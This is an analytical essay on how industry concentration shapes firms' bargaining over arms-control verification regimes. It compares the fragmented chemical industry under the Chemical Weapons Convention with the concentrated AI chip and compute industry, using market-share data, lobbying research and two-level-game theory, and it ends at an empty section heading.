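# Concentrated and Fragmented Industries in Bargaining over Verification Regimes

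## Chemical plants, AI firms and the terms they bargain over

A verification regime is the set of declarations, inspections and technical checks that parties to an agreement use to learn whether the others are keeping it. When the agreement covers a technology with large civilian uses, the checks reach private companies, which therefore take an interest in its wording. The Chemical Weapons Convention brought international inspectors into commercial chemical plants, and scientists who advise the United Nations have since described how comparable checks on artificial intelligence (AI) might work. Chemical production is spread across thousands of plants, whose owners deal with governments largely through trade associations. In AI, a few firms hold most of the specialised chips and computing power, and each is large enough to lobby a government alone. The history of arms control and the recent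 politics of AI both offer some evidence of how far this difference changes the terms that firms can get.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that members comply. Only four states remained outside it in September 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses, so the convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by their danger and civilian value. It also covers other plants that may be able to make weapons-related materials. By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had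 carried out 4,891 inspections of industry in more than 80 countries, or roughly 170 a year.

### What a regime asks of a company

A chemical company first declares, typically once a year, what a site makes, processes or consumes. Some declared sites then receive a routine inspection, which checks the declaration and does not imply any suspicion. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and may take samples, while company staff escort them and answer questions. The convention also allows a state that suspects another of a violation to request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site. The suspected state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the visit. No state had requested one when the OPCW wrote its paper.

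An AI regime would need to check different things. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the number of AI chips in use and their energy consumption, where the chips are, what data developers train on, and whether AI systems follow declared protocols. Some of this information could come from human auditors, and some from software logs that are hard to falsify or from devices in or near the chips. One of the simpler ideas is location verification, a technical or physical check that a chip is in the country its owner declared. A model's inner workings are much harder to check, and the board considers present techniques inadequate for that.

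Companies fear losing their secrets most. A competent chemist who sees the temperatures, catalysts and raw materials in a plant may work out a process that the company chose never to patent. A frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, has to protect both its training methods and the model itself, which a thief could copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists leaks of sensitive commercial information among the risks of governing AI through its hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that even basic facts, such as the location or size of a computing facility, can reveal more than the owner intended.

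Firms also worry about more ordinary burdens. Inspections take staff time and money, they can delay production or a training run, and even a routine visit can look like an accusation if it becomes public. These burdens probably fall unevenly. Preparing for a visit takes a larger share of a small firm's budget than of a large one's, while the firm with the best technology has the most to lose from a leak.

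Most of the bargaining is about how to limit such harm. Firms want to know which sites fall under the rules, how much warning they get, what inspectors may see and who reads the results. One common solution is managed access, which lets a site hide secrets unrelated to the inspection while still answering the inspectors' question. Another is the facility agreement, which sets how inspections at one site will run.

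### Measuring concentration

An industry is concentrated when a few firms hold most of its output or capacity, and fragmented when many firms each hold a small share. Economists commonly measure concentration in two ways, the simpler of which is to add up the market shares of the four largest firms. If those firms hold 30, 20, 10 and 5 percent, the four-firm share is 65 percent, however many smaller firms divide the rest.

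The Herfindahl-Hirschman index takes every firm into account. It is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one firm's share in percent. Suppose that 35 small firms with 1 percent each make up the rest of the market above. The index is then 900 + 400 + 100 + 25 + 35 = 1,460. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with a great many equal firms scores close to zero. American competition authorities generally regard a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and anything higher as highly concentrated, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains.

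Squaring the market shares gives extra weight to the largest firm. If the four largest firms in the example each held 16.25 percent, their joint share would still be 65 percent, but the index would fall to about 1,090. This matters for bargaining because the largest firm may be pivotal, meaning that its refusal alone would leave a regime covering too little of the industry to be worth having. It is impossible to tell from the four-firm share whether such a firm exists. The index offers some indication, but the largest firm's own share is a better guide.

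### The chemical industry that the convention reached

The U.S. Census Bureau's *1997 Economic Census* counted 13,513 chemical manufacturing establishments in the year the convention took effect. By 2022 there were 14,961, according to the bureau's *Chemical Manufacturers Produce Everything from Medicine to Fertilizer* (2026). An establishment is a single place of business, so one company may own dozens. The 1997 count included more than 4,600 makers of paint, adhesives, soap and similar products, many of which mix chemicals that others produced.

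The convention's burden fell on a much smaller group. Before the United States ratified it in 1997, a White House working group estimated that it would affect about 2,000 American companies, and dismissed the critics' figure of 8,000. About 1,800 would only have to tick a box for the range of organic chemicals they produced, while about 140 were likely to face routine inspections and fuller reporting. These estimates come from the Federation of American Scientists' copy of *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The working group wrote this sheet to win support for ratification, so it had a motive to keep the numbers low, but even 140 companies is many more than a handful.

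The same sheet gives the size of the associations that represented them. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had 193 member companies, which held more than 90 percent of the country's capacity for basic chemicals. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association had over 260 members, typically small businesses. The drug companies' association had over 100 members, and the biotechnology association had more than 650 companies and affiliated organisations. No single company could claim to speak for the chemical industry, but the Chemical Manufacturers Association came close for basic chemicals, and a large proportion of the 140 companies belonged to it.

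Other countries had many sites too. China declared 1,425 industrial facilities for 2014, according to its own report on carrying out the convention, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*. All but 214 were in the broad class of plants that make unscheduled chemicals. With so many sites around the world and so few inspectors, most owners rarely get a visit. Britain received six routine inspections in 2023, one at a government defence laboratory, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

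Some product markets within the chemical industry are highly concentrated. In 2022 the four largest American petrochemical producers accounted for about 74.2 percent of their industry's shipments, compared with 24.7 percent for the top four makers of medicinal and botanical products, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. The convention still faced a fragmented industry because its rules covered many such markets at once.

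### The AI industry, layer by layer

Companies need computing power, or compute, to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Different firms lead in designing, making, owning and using these chips.

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the world's stock of these chips, found in data from January 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60 percent of total AI compute. Chips designed by Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest. Nvidia's share alone adds more than 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, twice the level at which American authorities call a market highly concentrated.

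Designers such as Nvidia have their chips made in foundries, factories that produce chips to other companies' orders. Taiwan's TSMC took 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), followed by Samsung with 5.9 percent, China's SMIC with 5.4 and Taiwan's UMC with 3.9. The four-firm share is 87.7 percent. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) lists the shares of the ten leading foundries, and squaring and adding them gives an index of about 5,350, compared with 5,000 for a market split between two equal firms.

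The result depends on how the market is defined. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, defines the foundry industry more broadly and expects TSMC to hold 44 percent of it in 2026. The UN Scientific Advisory Board puts TSMC's share of a narrower market, production of the world's most advanced AI chips, at about 90 percent. An AI regime would mainly concern advanced chips, so the narrower definition seems right here.

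Ownership is less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 25 percent. Meta had roughly 10 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which leaves some 36 percent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. If those three held equal shares, the five companies would add a little under 1,160 points to the index, and somewhat more if their shares were unequal. That makes ownership only moderately concentrated, though by Epoch AI's count the five companies' share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

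The number of frontier developers depends on the threshold used to define them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) covers five of the largest, chosen by compute rather than model quality. It estimates their compute at the end of 2025 in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either may have had the most compute. Together, the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so a regime that inspected only them would miss a great deal of hardware.

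| Market and date | Largest firm | Largest firms together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medicinal and botanical products, 2022 | – | 24.7% (four firms) | U.S. Census Bureau |
| US petrochemicals, 2022 | – | 74.2% (four firms) | U.S. Census Bureau |
| AI chip design, January 2026 | Nvidia, over 60% | – | Epoch AI |
| Chip foundries, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC, 72.5% | 87.7% (four firms) | TrendForce |
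| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | Google, about 25% | 71% (five firms) | Epoch AI |
| Use of AI compute by frontier developers, end of 2025 | OpenAI, 10–15% | Under half (five firms) | Epoch AI |

Fabrication is the most concentrated layer, followed by chip design. Ownership of compute is much less concentrated, but Google's share of the world total is still about as large as the combined share of the four biggest American makers of medicinal and botanical products in their own market. Large compute owners would also see inspectors far more often than chemical firms do. If the OPCW's roughly 170 yearly industry visits all went to the five largest owners of compute, each would be visited about every ten days.

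The layers also overlap. Google designs chips, owns more compute than anyone else and trains frontier models, so a government that needs the consent of all three layers has to bargain with Google at each one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. An inspector checking an OpenAI training run would probably be examining machines that belong to Microsoft, Oracle or the cloud company CoreWeave, and would need the cooperation of both the owner and OpenAI. The OECD notes that companies in this supply chain increasingly combine several layers and hold stakes in one another.

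Chinese firms have small shares of these world totals. SMIC and two other Chinese foundries in the top ten together took 8.5 percent of foundry revenue. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American owners, though Epoch AI's figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. In China's own market for AI servers, Chinese chipmakers supplied 41 percent in 2025, against 55 percent for Nvidia, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. None of the five developers in Epoch AI's September estimates is Chinese, but its May analysis describes open models such as those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as not far behind in quality. World shares understate how much these firms would matter, because an agreement that the United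 States signs to learn what happens in China has little value without them.

### Governments at the table, firms behind them

Companies are not parties to treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as quoted in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), places the duty to declare chemicals on "each State Party". Each government must therefore pass laws requiring its companies to supply the information and admit inspectors. Britain does this through the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, with the energy department, DESNZ, as the national authority. According to DESNZ's guidance for inspected firms, there were intensive consultations with the chemical industry before the convention took effect.

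A firm therefore presses its own government, which then negotiates with other governments. A company's objection can shape a treaty only if some government adopts it, or if other governments expect the company to make the treaty hard to ratify or carry out at home. This arrangement has a gap where the AI industry is most concentrated, because TSMC has its headquarters and most of its advanced factories in Taiwan, which most states do not recognise and which is not a member of the United Nations.

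Concentration can also help the governments. Sastry and colleagues cite the small number of chip suppliers as one reason compute is a practical place to regulate AI, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise expects that a regime would need fewer players to agree. A regulator can find five companies more easily than 2,000, but it loses far more if one of the five holds out than if one of 2,000 chemical firms does.

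It is not obvious which effect is stronger, and the answer may vary across parts of the bargain. One part is leverage, which depends on what a firm can withhold that its government needs, and on whether a threat to withhold it is believable when the same government controls its exports and buys its products. Another is the carve-out, an exemption from a rule. In a fragmented industry, an exemption usually has to cover a whole class of plants. Where one company holds a quarter or three quarters of a market, a threshold that looks neutral can be firm-specific, meaning that in practice it serves one firm or a very few. A third part is control over the regime as a whole, or whether a single firm could block it or write its terms, where a chemical company would have had to persuade a few hundred others first.

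## What theory and lobbying data predict about concentration

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why some groups organise politically more easily than others. A favourable rule usually benefits every firm in an industry, including those that did nothing to obtain it, so each firm is tempted to free-ride by letting the others pay. Olson argued that small groups suffer less from this problem because each member may gain enough to justify paying the cost alone.

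Suppose milder inspection rules would save an industry $10 million, and a successful lobbying campaign costs $1 million. A firm that stood to get a quarter of the savings would gain $2.5 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign if it had to. Two thousand equal firms would gain $5,000 each. They could fund the campaign with $500 each, but a firm that kept its $500 would still get the $5,000. By this reasoning, the owners of AI compute should find it easier to organise than chemical firms do.

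### Lobbying alone or through an association

American lobbying records only partly fit Olson's argument. In *Competition and Political Organization*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2011) used trade policy reports from 1999 to 2001 that lobbyists had to file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. These reports name the client, the payment and the issue. Bombardini and Trebbi matched nearly all the clients to an industry by hand, then calculated the shares of each industry's lobbying money that came from individual firms and from trade associations.

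Individual firms paid for 67 percent of lobbying on average, but few industries were close to that average. In 40 to 55 percent of industries, depending on the sample, firms acting alone did more than 90 percent of the lobbying. In another 15 to 20 percent, associations did more than 90 percent. Over 84 percent of industries lobbied on trade at some point between 1998 and 2008, so free-riding did not keep many of them out of politics altogether.

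Firms in concentrated industries were more likely to lobby alone, though concentration evidently does not determine how an industry will behave. When the four largest firms' share of output was ten percentage points higher, the underlying tendency to lobby alone was about 7 points higher. The observed share rose by only about 1.4 points, partly because it was already 100 percent in many industries. Both estimates fall by roughly half once Bombardini and Trebbi account for how similar the firms' products are, and in one version the effect of concentration is no longer statistically significant. Applied to the two American markets compared earlier, the larger estimates imply that petrochemical makers' underlying tendency to lobby alone is some 35 points higher than that of medicinal and botanical producers, with an expected gap of about 7 points in the observed share.

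The similarity of products had a clearer effect. Where customers could not easily switch between products, the underlying tendency to lobby alone was 18 to 28 points higher than elsewhere. Bombardini and Trebbi explain this with a model of two domestic firms, each of which faces a foreign rival with an identical product. A tariff raises the foreign firm's costs and lets the domestic firm charge more:

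pᵢ = c + T + tᵢ

Here pᵢ is firm i's price, c is the cost of production, T is a tariff on the whole industry's products and tᵢ is a tariff on firm i's product alone. An association lobbies for T, and a firm acting alone lobbies for tᵢ. Each firm gives the association too little because it ignores the benefit to the other firm. But a firm that wins a tariff only on its own product becomes more expensive than its domestic competitor, and it loses customers if the two products are very similar. Above a certain degree of similarity, both firms do better by raising all prices together.

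In a 2009 working paper, an earlier version of the study, Bombardini and Trebbi extend the model to many firms. More firms make free-riding worse, as Olson expected, but they also give customers more alternatives to any firm that raises its price alone. Either effect can prevail. Bombardini and Trebbi also find that industries that lobbied through associations got more protection. A 40-percentage-point rise in the associations' share of lobbying raised tariffs by 5.4 percent and non-tariff barriers by 31.5 to 37.7 percent.

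In the model, more firms lead to more joint lobbying only if governments respond less to an association's money than to a firm's, but the results on protection suggest that they respond more. Bombardini and Trebbi acknowledge the conflict and suggest that politicians may find associations' information more useful, or that associations' aims may be closer to the government's. If either is right, a large firm that lobbies alone does not necessarily get more than a small firm in a good association.

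### From tariffs to inspections

A tariff on one firm's product resembles a firm-specific carve-out, while a tariff on a whole industry is closer to a general protection such as managed access. If the analogy holds, chemical firms are likely to ask through their associations for limits that help them all, and large AI firms are likely to ask separately for terms that suit their own interests.

However, the analogy is imperfect because a tariff lets a firm raise its price, whereas an exemption from inspection lowers its costs. An exempt firm can undercut competitors that are still inspected, and it gains most when customers switch easily. The mechanism that unites makers of similar goods over tariffs could therefore divide them over exemptions. The data also measure only money spent on lobbying, but a firm can put pressure on a government by refusing to let inspectors into a data centre.

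Later research covers whole international agreements, which are somewhat closer to a verification regime. *Lobbying for Globalization* (Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and Parenti, 2020) records who lobbied for or against each American free trade agreement and how much they spent. Manufacturing firms spent more than ten times as much as industry groups and 58 times as much as trade unions. The firms that lobbied were unusually large and international, and they supported ratification in over 99 percent of cases. The paper explains this with a model in which only the exporters with the most to gain find lobbying worthwhile and smaller exporters benefit without paying, much as Olson would have expected.

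Big firms do not always get the agreement they want. In 2016, 276 firms filed 1,041 reports in support of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that President Obama had signed that February. Congress never voted on it, and President Trump withdrew from it on his first day in office. These firms wanted the agreement because it would open markets. An AI company may expect little from an inspection agreement except costs, so its support is much less certain.

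Some trade agreements now include environmental and labour standards, which firms experience more as regulation than as market access. *Cross-Border Lobbying* (Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and colleagues, 2024) reports that multinational companies also dominate the lobbying on those terms. Large firms may have less influence over national security measures. Many rich countries have recently restricted foreign investment on security grounds, and Bauerle Danzman (2025), in *Securitized political economy, investment regulation and business influence in a geoeconomic era*, finds it puzzling that no effective business lobby seems to have opposed the restrictions. The largest global firms should have been the best placed to do so. Since a government would probably present AI inspections as a security measure, the trade results may overstate what large firms could achieve.

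### When one firm can block a regime

Lobbying is one source of influence, and the ability to withhold something the regime needs is another. Let T now stand for the share of an industry that a regime must cover to be worth having, and s for one firm's share. If that firm refuses and all the others take part, coverage is 1 − s. The regime fails when

1 − s < T, or equivalently s > 1 − T.

A firm is pivotal if the regime cannot reach its required coverage without it. If the regime needs 90 percent coverage, any firm with more than 10 percent of the industry can block it. A firm with 25 percent, for example, would leave coverage at 75 percent by refusing. In an industry of 2,000 equal firms, each holds 0.05 percent, so 201 firms would have to refuse together to block the regime, since 200 refusals would still leave coverage at exactly 90 percent.

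The Epoch AI and TrendForce market share estimates cited earlier show how low a target would have to be for the largest AI firms to lose their veto.

| Firm and what it holds | Share | Can block alone if the regime needs more than |
|---|---|---|
| One of 2,000 equal chemical firms | 0.05% | 99.95% |
| Meta, ownership of AI compute | about 10% | about 90% |
| Google, ownership of AI compute | about 25% | about 75% |
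| Nvidia, AI chips by computing power | over 60% | under 40% |
| TSMC, foundry revenue | 72.5% | 27.5% |

With a 90 percent target for compute, Google is pivotal and Meta is at the limit. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together own about 36 percent, so at least one of them has 12 percent or more and is also pivotal. Chinese companies together own too little to block the regime by this measure, but in an agreement between the United States and China, the relevant figure would presumably be a firm's share of its own country's compute.

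Ninety percent may also be too low a target. Google DeepMind and Anthropic each used roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a regime covering 90 percent could leave enough hardware uninspected for a frontier developer to work with. If the target were 95 percent, every firm with more than 5 percent would have a veto.

Chemical firms can still refuse together if someone organises them. The members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association held far more capacity for basic chemicals than they would have needed to block a regime in that market. But the association would have had difficulty keeping them together, since a company that cooperated might have won favour with the government. Google does not need to hold a coalition together to refuse cooperation at its own data centres.

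All this assumes that the government cannot compel the firm. Suppose instead that it can bring a fraction g of the firm's capacity under inspection whether the firm agrees or not. Coverage after a refusal is then 1 − s(1 − g), and the firm is pivotal only if

s(1 − g) > 1 − T.

With 25 percent of capacity, Google loses its veto over a 90 percent target once the government can force open 60 percent of the company's share. If the government can compel access to all capacity, no firm is pivotal, whatever its size. Governments can use licences, contracts and court orders to compel firms, and in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic the Pentagon tried to coerce a single AI firm. But compulsion takes time and may provoke a court case, and inspectors who arrive against a company's will still need its engineers to explain what they find. A government may therefore prefer to give the firm some of what it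 wants. It also has far less power over capacity in another country, which matters for a firm like TSMC.

A pivotal firm must also be willing to carry out its threat. A chip designer that depends on export licences, or a cloud company with large defence contracts, could lose more by refusing than by admitting inspectors. We can use a firm's market share to estimate how much its refusal would damage the regime, but not how likely it is to refuse.

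On the other hand, a government can watch five companies closely and take each to court if necessary. The companies are also rivals. Google has good reason to object if Microsoft gets an exemption and Google does not, and a developer that accepts inspection early can help write the rules its competitors will have to follow.

This competition probably does more to limit carve-outs than to remove vetoes. The government needs both Google and Amazon to reach the 90 percent target, so one company's consent can't make up for the other's refusal, and each can hold out for more. Rivalry weakens a veto only if the refusing firm's share falls as customers, contracts or new chips move to firms that cooperate, and that shift could take years.

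### Firms at the domestic negotiating table

A firm can veto a treaty only through its own government. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described international negotiations as a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators from two countries reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's constituents decide whether to accept it. Putnam quotes Robert Strauss, an American trade negotiator, who recalled spending as much time bargaining with domestic industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments.

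Putnam's second step, ratification, includes more than a vote in parliament. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund an austerity programme and trade unions withhold the cooperation the programme requires, ratification has failed in practice. The same would be true if a government signed an AI agreement and the owner of a quarter of the compute kept inspectors out. Putnam distinguishes breaking a promise on purpose from being unable to keep it, which he calls involuntary defection. The other side may find it hard to tell which has happened, and in arms control that could be dangerous.

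A side's win-set is the set of agreements its constituents would accept. A deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap, and neither side can change the terms at home without reopening the talks. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that, in the nuclear test ban negotiations of early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. If those were the true limits, the win-sets did not overlap on that point. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

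A pivotal firm can shrink a win-set in the same way. If one country needs at least five visits a year to each large data centre and the other would tolerate up to eight, they can agree on any number from five to eight. But if a pivotal firm in the second country will accept no more than four, no agreement is possible unless its government overrules the firm or buys its consent. The firm may also be useful to its country's negotiators, who can truthfully tell the other side that four visits are all they can deliver, so governments sometimes have a reason to let a powerful company look stubborn.

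### How much inspectors may see

The number of visits matters less than what inspectors learn on them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often fail to agree because the access that would prove compliance also exposes military weaknesses. In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other watches for it. Let τ be the probability that monitoring catches a violation. It must reach some minimum, τ_low, or the first state will be tempted to cheat. But more openness also gives the watching state information it could use in a war or an arms race, and above some level, τ_high, it would rather exploit that advantage than keep the agreement. A deal with inspections is possible only if

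τ_low ≤ τ_high.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no upper limit, and Coe and Vaynman show that the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In reality, the lower limit is often above the upper one. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the most successful arms limits applied to large warships, which states could count through espionage without sending inspectors.

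Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be milder where the sites are few, large and run by civilian firms with no security role. They contrast a ban on producing nuclear material for bombs, which would require visits to a few big plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which could be done quickly at almost any military base. A concentrated industry looks promising by this standard, since the large data centres belong mostly to a few civilian companies. But the model leaves out trade secrets. A company that fears for its training methods may accept less openness than its government would, and if the company is pivotal, its limit determines how much openness is possible.

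In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how far the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to look more closely when uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals more about other things, including commercial secrets, when the technology is highly integrated. They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time.

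| | Few uses | Highly integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that avoid or restrict inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspection of a narrow field | Cyber weapons, drones: almost no agreements |

Chemical technology is hard to classify because armed forces have few uses for it, but it is used throughout the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe connect this civilian use with the chemical industry's pressure for limits on inspection that would protect its trade secrets. Commercial integration gives firms a reason to bargain, but it does not determine whether they bargain as one association or as separate companies, and Vaynman and Volpe do not measure concentration.

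They place AI in the bottom right box, which they call the dead zone, and expect the obstacles to controlling it to be insurmountable. They argue that telling military from civilian AI would require access to each system's inner workings, which states would refuse. This argument is persuasive for an agreement about what AI systems do, but less so for one about hardware. Their survey deliberately leaves out components such as microprocessors, and counting chips or measuring the size of training runs would not require reading a model's code. Daley points out that a training cluster of thousands of chips is a large industrial installation whose power and cooling needs are conspicuous.

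Integration remains a problem with hardware, though. The same cluster may serve a commercial product one day and an intelligence agency the next, and logs of its use could show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power. Daley argues that monitoring should let the inspected side check exactly what was collected, kept and passed on, but considers it still conjecture that anyone can build such a system to withstand a hostile state.

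### When a country has only one producer

Publishing only totals is a common way to protect companies, but it fails when a total covers a single company. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, requires each government to report its production, imports and exports of every controlled substance, according to the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. If ten companies make a substance in one country, readers can learn little about any of them from the national production figure, but if only one does, that figure is the company's output, even if the company isn't named.

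When there are only two producers, a published total lets each work out the other's output. If the total is 100 tonnes and one company made 60, it knows its rival made 40. Even with several producers, the total roughly reveals the output of a dominant one. If one firm holds 90 percent of the market, the total exceeds that firm's output by only about 11 percent. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, so publishing a figure for world production would come close to publishing TSMC's own.

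The Vienna Convention, the framework treaty behind the protocol, calls for confidential information to be aggregated before release. A United Nations handbook on the protocol from the early 1990s has an annex of "non-confidential data". A secretariat can combine several countries' figures until no single company stands out, but outsiders then can't tell from the combined figure whether any one country kept its promises, which is the purpose of a verification regime. The remaining option is to give inspectors the detailed figures and publish less, which requires the company to trust the inspectors with its secrets.

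A sole producer has a legitimate reason to ask for special treatment of its data, but other governments may struggle to tell that request from an attempt to avoid scrutiny. For AI companies, the risk of disclosure would grow with every report. Daley warns that a series of aggregate figures on chip use could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially to anyone who combined them with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring.

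## The Chemical Weapons Convention: thousands of plants and a few trade associations

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons. A part of the American chemical industry that had made poison gas during the First World War lobbied successfully against Senate approval of it, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the U.S. Congress. Seventy years later, the industry's main association was asking the Senate to approve a much stricter treaty that would bring foreign inspectors into its members' plants.

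### From opposition to support

The change began during the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could ruin their reputations. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association began to support negotiations on a global ban. The industry no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost it no sales, and opposing one would look bad. The association also expected better terms if it helped draft the ban than if it waited for governments to finish.

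The association's support was cautious for a long time. Its board did not adopt a formal policy of working for the treaty until October 1987. The association set up a work group of senior executives from ten large companies, which met American officials regularly. The group's chairman, Will Carpenter of Monsanto, said in January 1989 that many members had accepted that a good treaty meant "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Fred Webber, the association's president, told senators in 1997 that this was no longer its position because negotiators had since solved the problem. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) records his exchange with the senators, at a hearing nine days before the Senate voted.

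Companies elsewhere had their own doubts, and Australia gave them a chance to settle their differences. According to *The Australia Group at 40*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the treaty talks in Geneva had stalled on technical questions, such as how to separate chemicals that matter for weapons from those in ordinary industrial use. Governments were also worried about the chemical trade. In 1983, Iraq had obtained about 500 tons of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of ballpoint ink, and used it to make mustard gas.

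In March 1989 Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister, proposed a conference of governments and chemical companies. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, recounts that many non-aligned states suspected a plan to tighten export controls, and that the response was so cautious that Australia seriously considered cancelling. Some objections disappeared when Australia renamed the event the Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons.

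The conference met in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989, with some 400 delegates and representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia jointly promised to work with governments for a global ban. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, the American, European, Japanese and Australian industries had negotiated for months beforehand because the major producers disagreed about inspections. The last obstacle was developing countries' fear that a ban would hold back their economies. The head of the Australian industry delegation said that the world's chemical industry had never before made a joint statement.

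Promising to work for a treaty is easier than consenting to a particular inspection. But the conference also led to a standing forum in which the American, European, Japanese, Canadian, Australian and British industry associations met regularly in Geneva and advised the negotiators on practical matters.

### Trial inspections and changes to the draft

Governments and companies tried out inspections at working plants before they agreed on the rules. In June 1986, Australia gave the Geneva conference a paper on a trial inspection in the chemical industry, according to the catalogue of CBW Events, an archive on chemical and biological weapons. The Chemical Manufacturers Association ran seven full trials at chemical facilities, and the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Industry, business support CWC* (1997) reports that the trials confirmed strong protection against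 industrial espionage. That document was campaign material and does not describe the plants or what the inspectors learned there.

Kathleen Bailey, a former arms control official who opposed the treaty, told the Senate committee about less reassuring results from mock inspections at two industrial chemical plants. The inspectors used a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies the chemicals in a sample. At one plant, they could detect a product at least three weeks after production had ended. At the other, they identified the product and some details of the process, including intermediate chemicals, from soil and water outside the buildings.

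Negotiators knew of this danger, so they limited the list of compounds that inspectors could search for and kept samples on site unless analysis there was inconclusive. Bailey replied that an inspector could smuggle out a sample in something as small as a ballpoint pen. Her evidence is more specific than the White House group's, but it concerns what a spy could learn, not how often inspectors would spy. The Office of Technology Assessment thought inspections might add only marginally to the threat, since there were many other ways to steal industrial secrets.

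The industry's experts changed the draft. The Office of Technology Assessment credits their forum with several provisions that limit how intrusive inspections can be and protect commercial information, and with helping to shape the procedures for visits to commercial plants. The treaty has a separate annex on confidential information and provides for facility agreements. William Reinsch, a Commerce Department official, told the Senate committee that a company would first identify the areas and procedures it did not want anyone to see, and his department would then draft an agreement that kept inspectors away from them.

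Chemical companies benefited from managed access, but the industry is harder to credit with this rule because defence ministries wanted it at least as much. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) describes an earlier British proposal for challenge inspections that would have let a state offer alternatives to full access, such as observation from outside or samples taken around the site. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that, although American negotiators often spoke of trade secrets, protecting military and intelligence sites was a much greater problem in the talks.

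In June 1991 the associations asked for more inspections, proposing that every plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients be subject to random inspection. A regime limited to plants that made chemicals with both civilian and military uses would have put most of the burden on Western countries, where most of those plants were. Negotiators widened the regime considerably, though less than the associations wanted. The U.S. government had at first liked the proposal, but then worried about exposing sensitive military sites that held controlled chemicals. Some developing countries also wanted narrower rules, to protect their young industries.

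The proposal made commercial sense for an industry with thousands of plants. If inspectors can make only a limited number of visits, adding plants to the list lowers each plant's chance of a visit. It also puts foreign competitors under the same rules. An industry with only a handful of sites cannot spread inspections this way.

### What an association could promise

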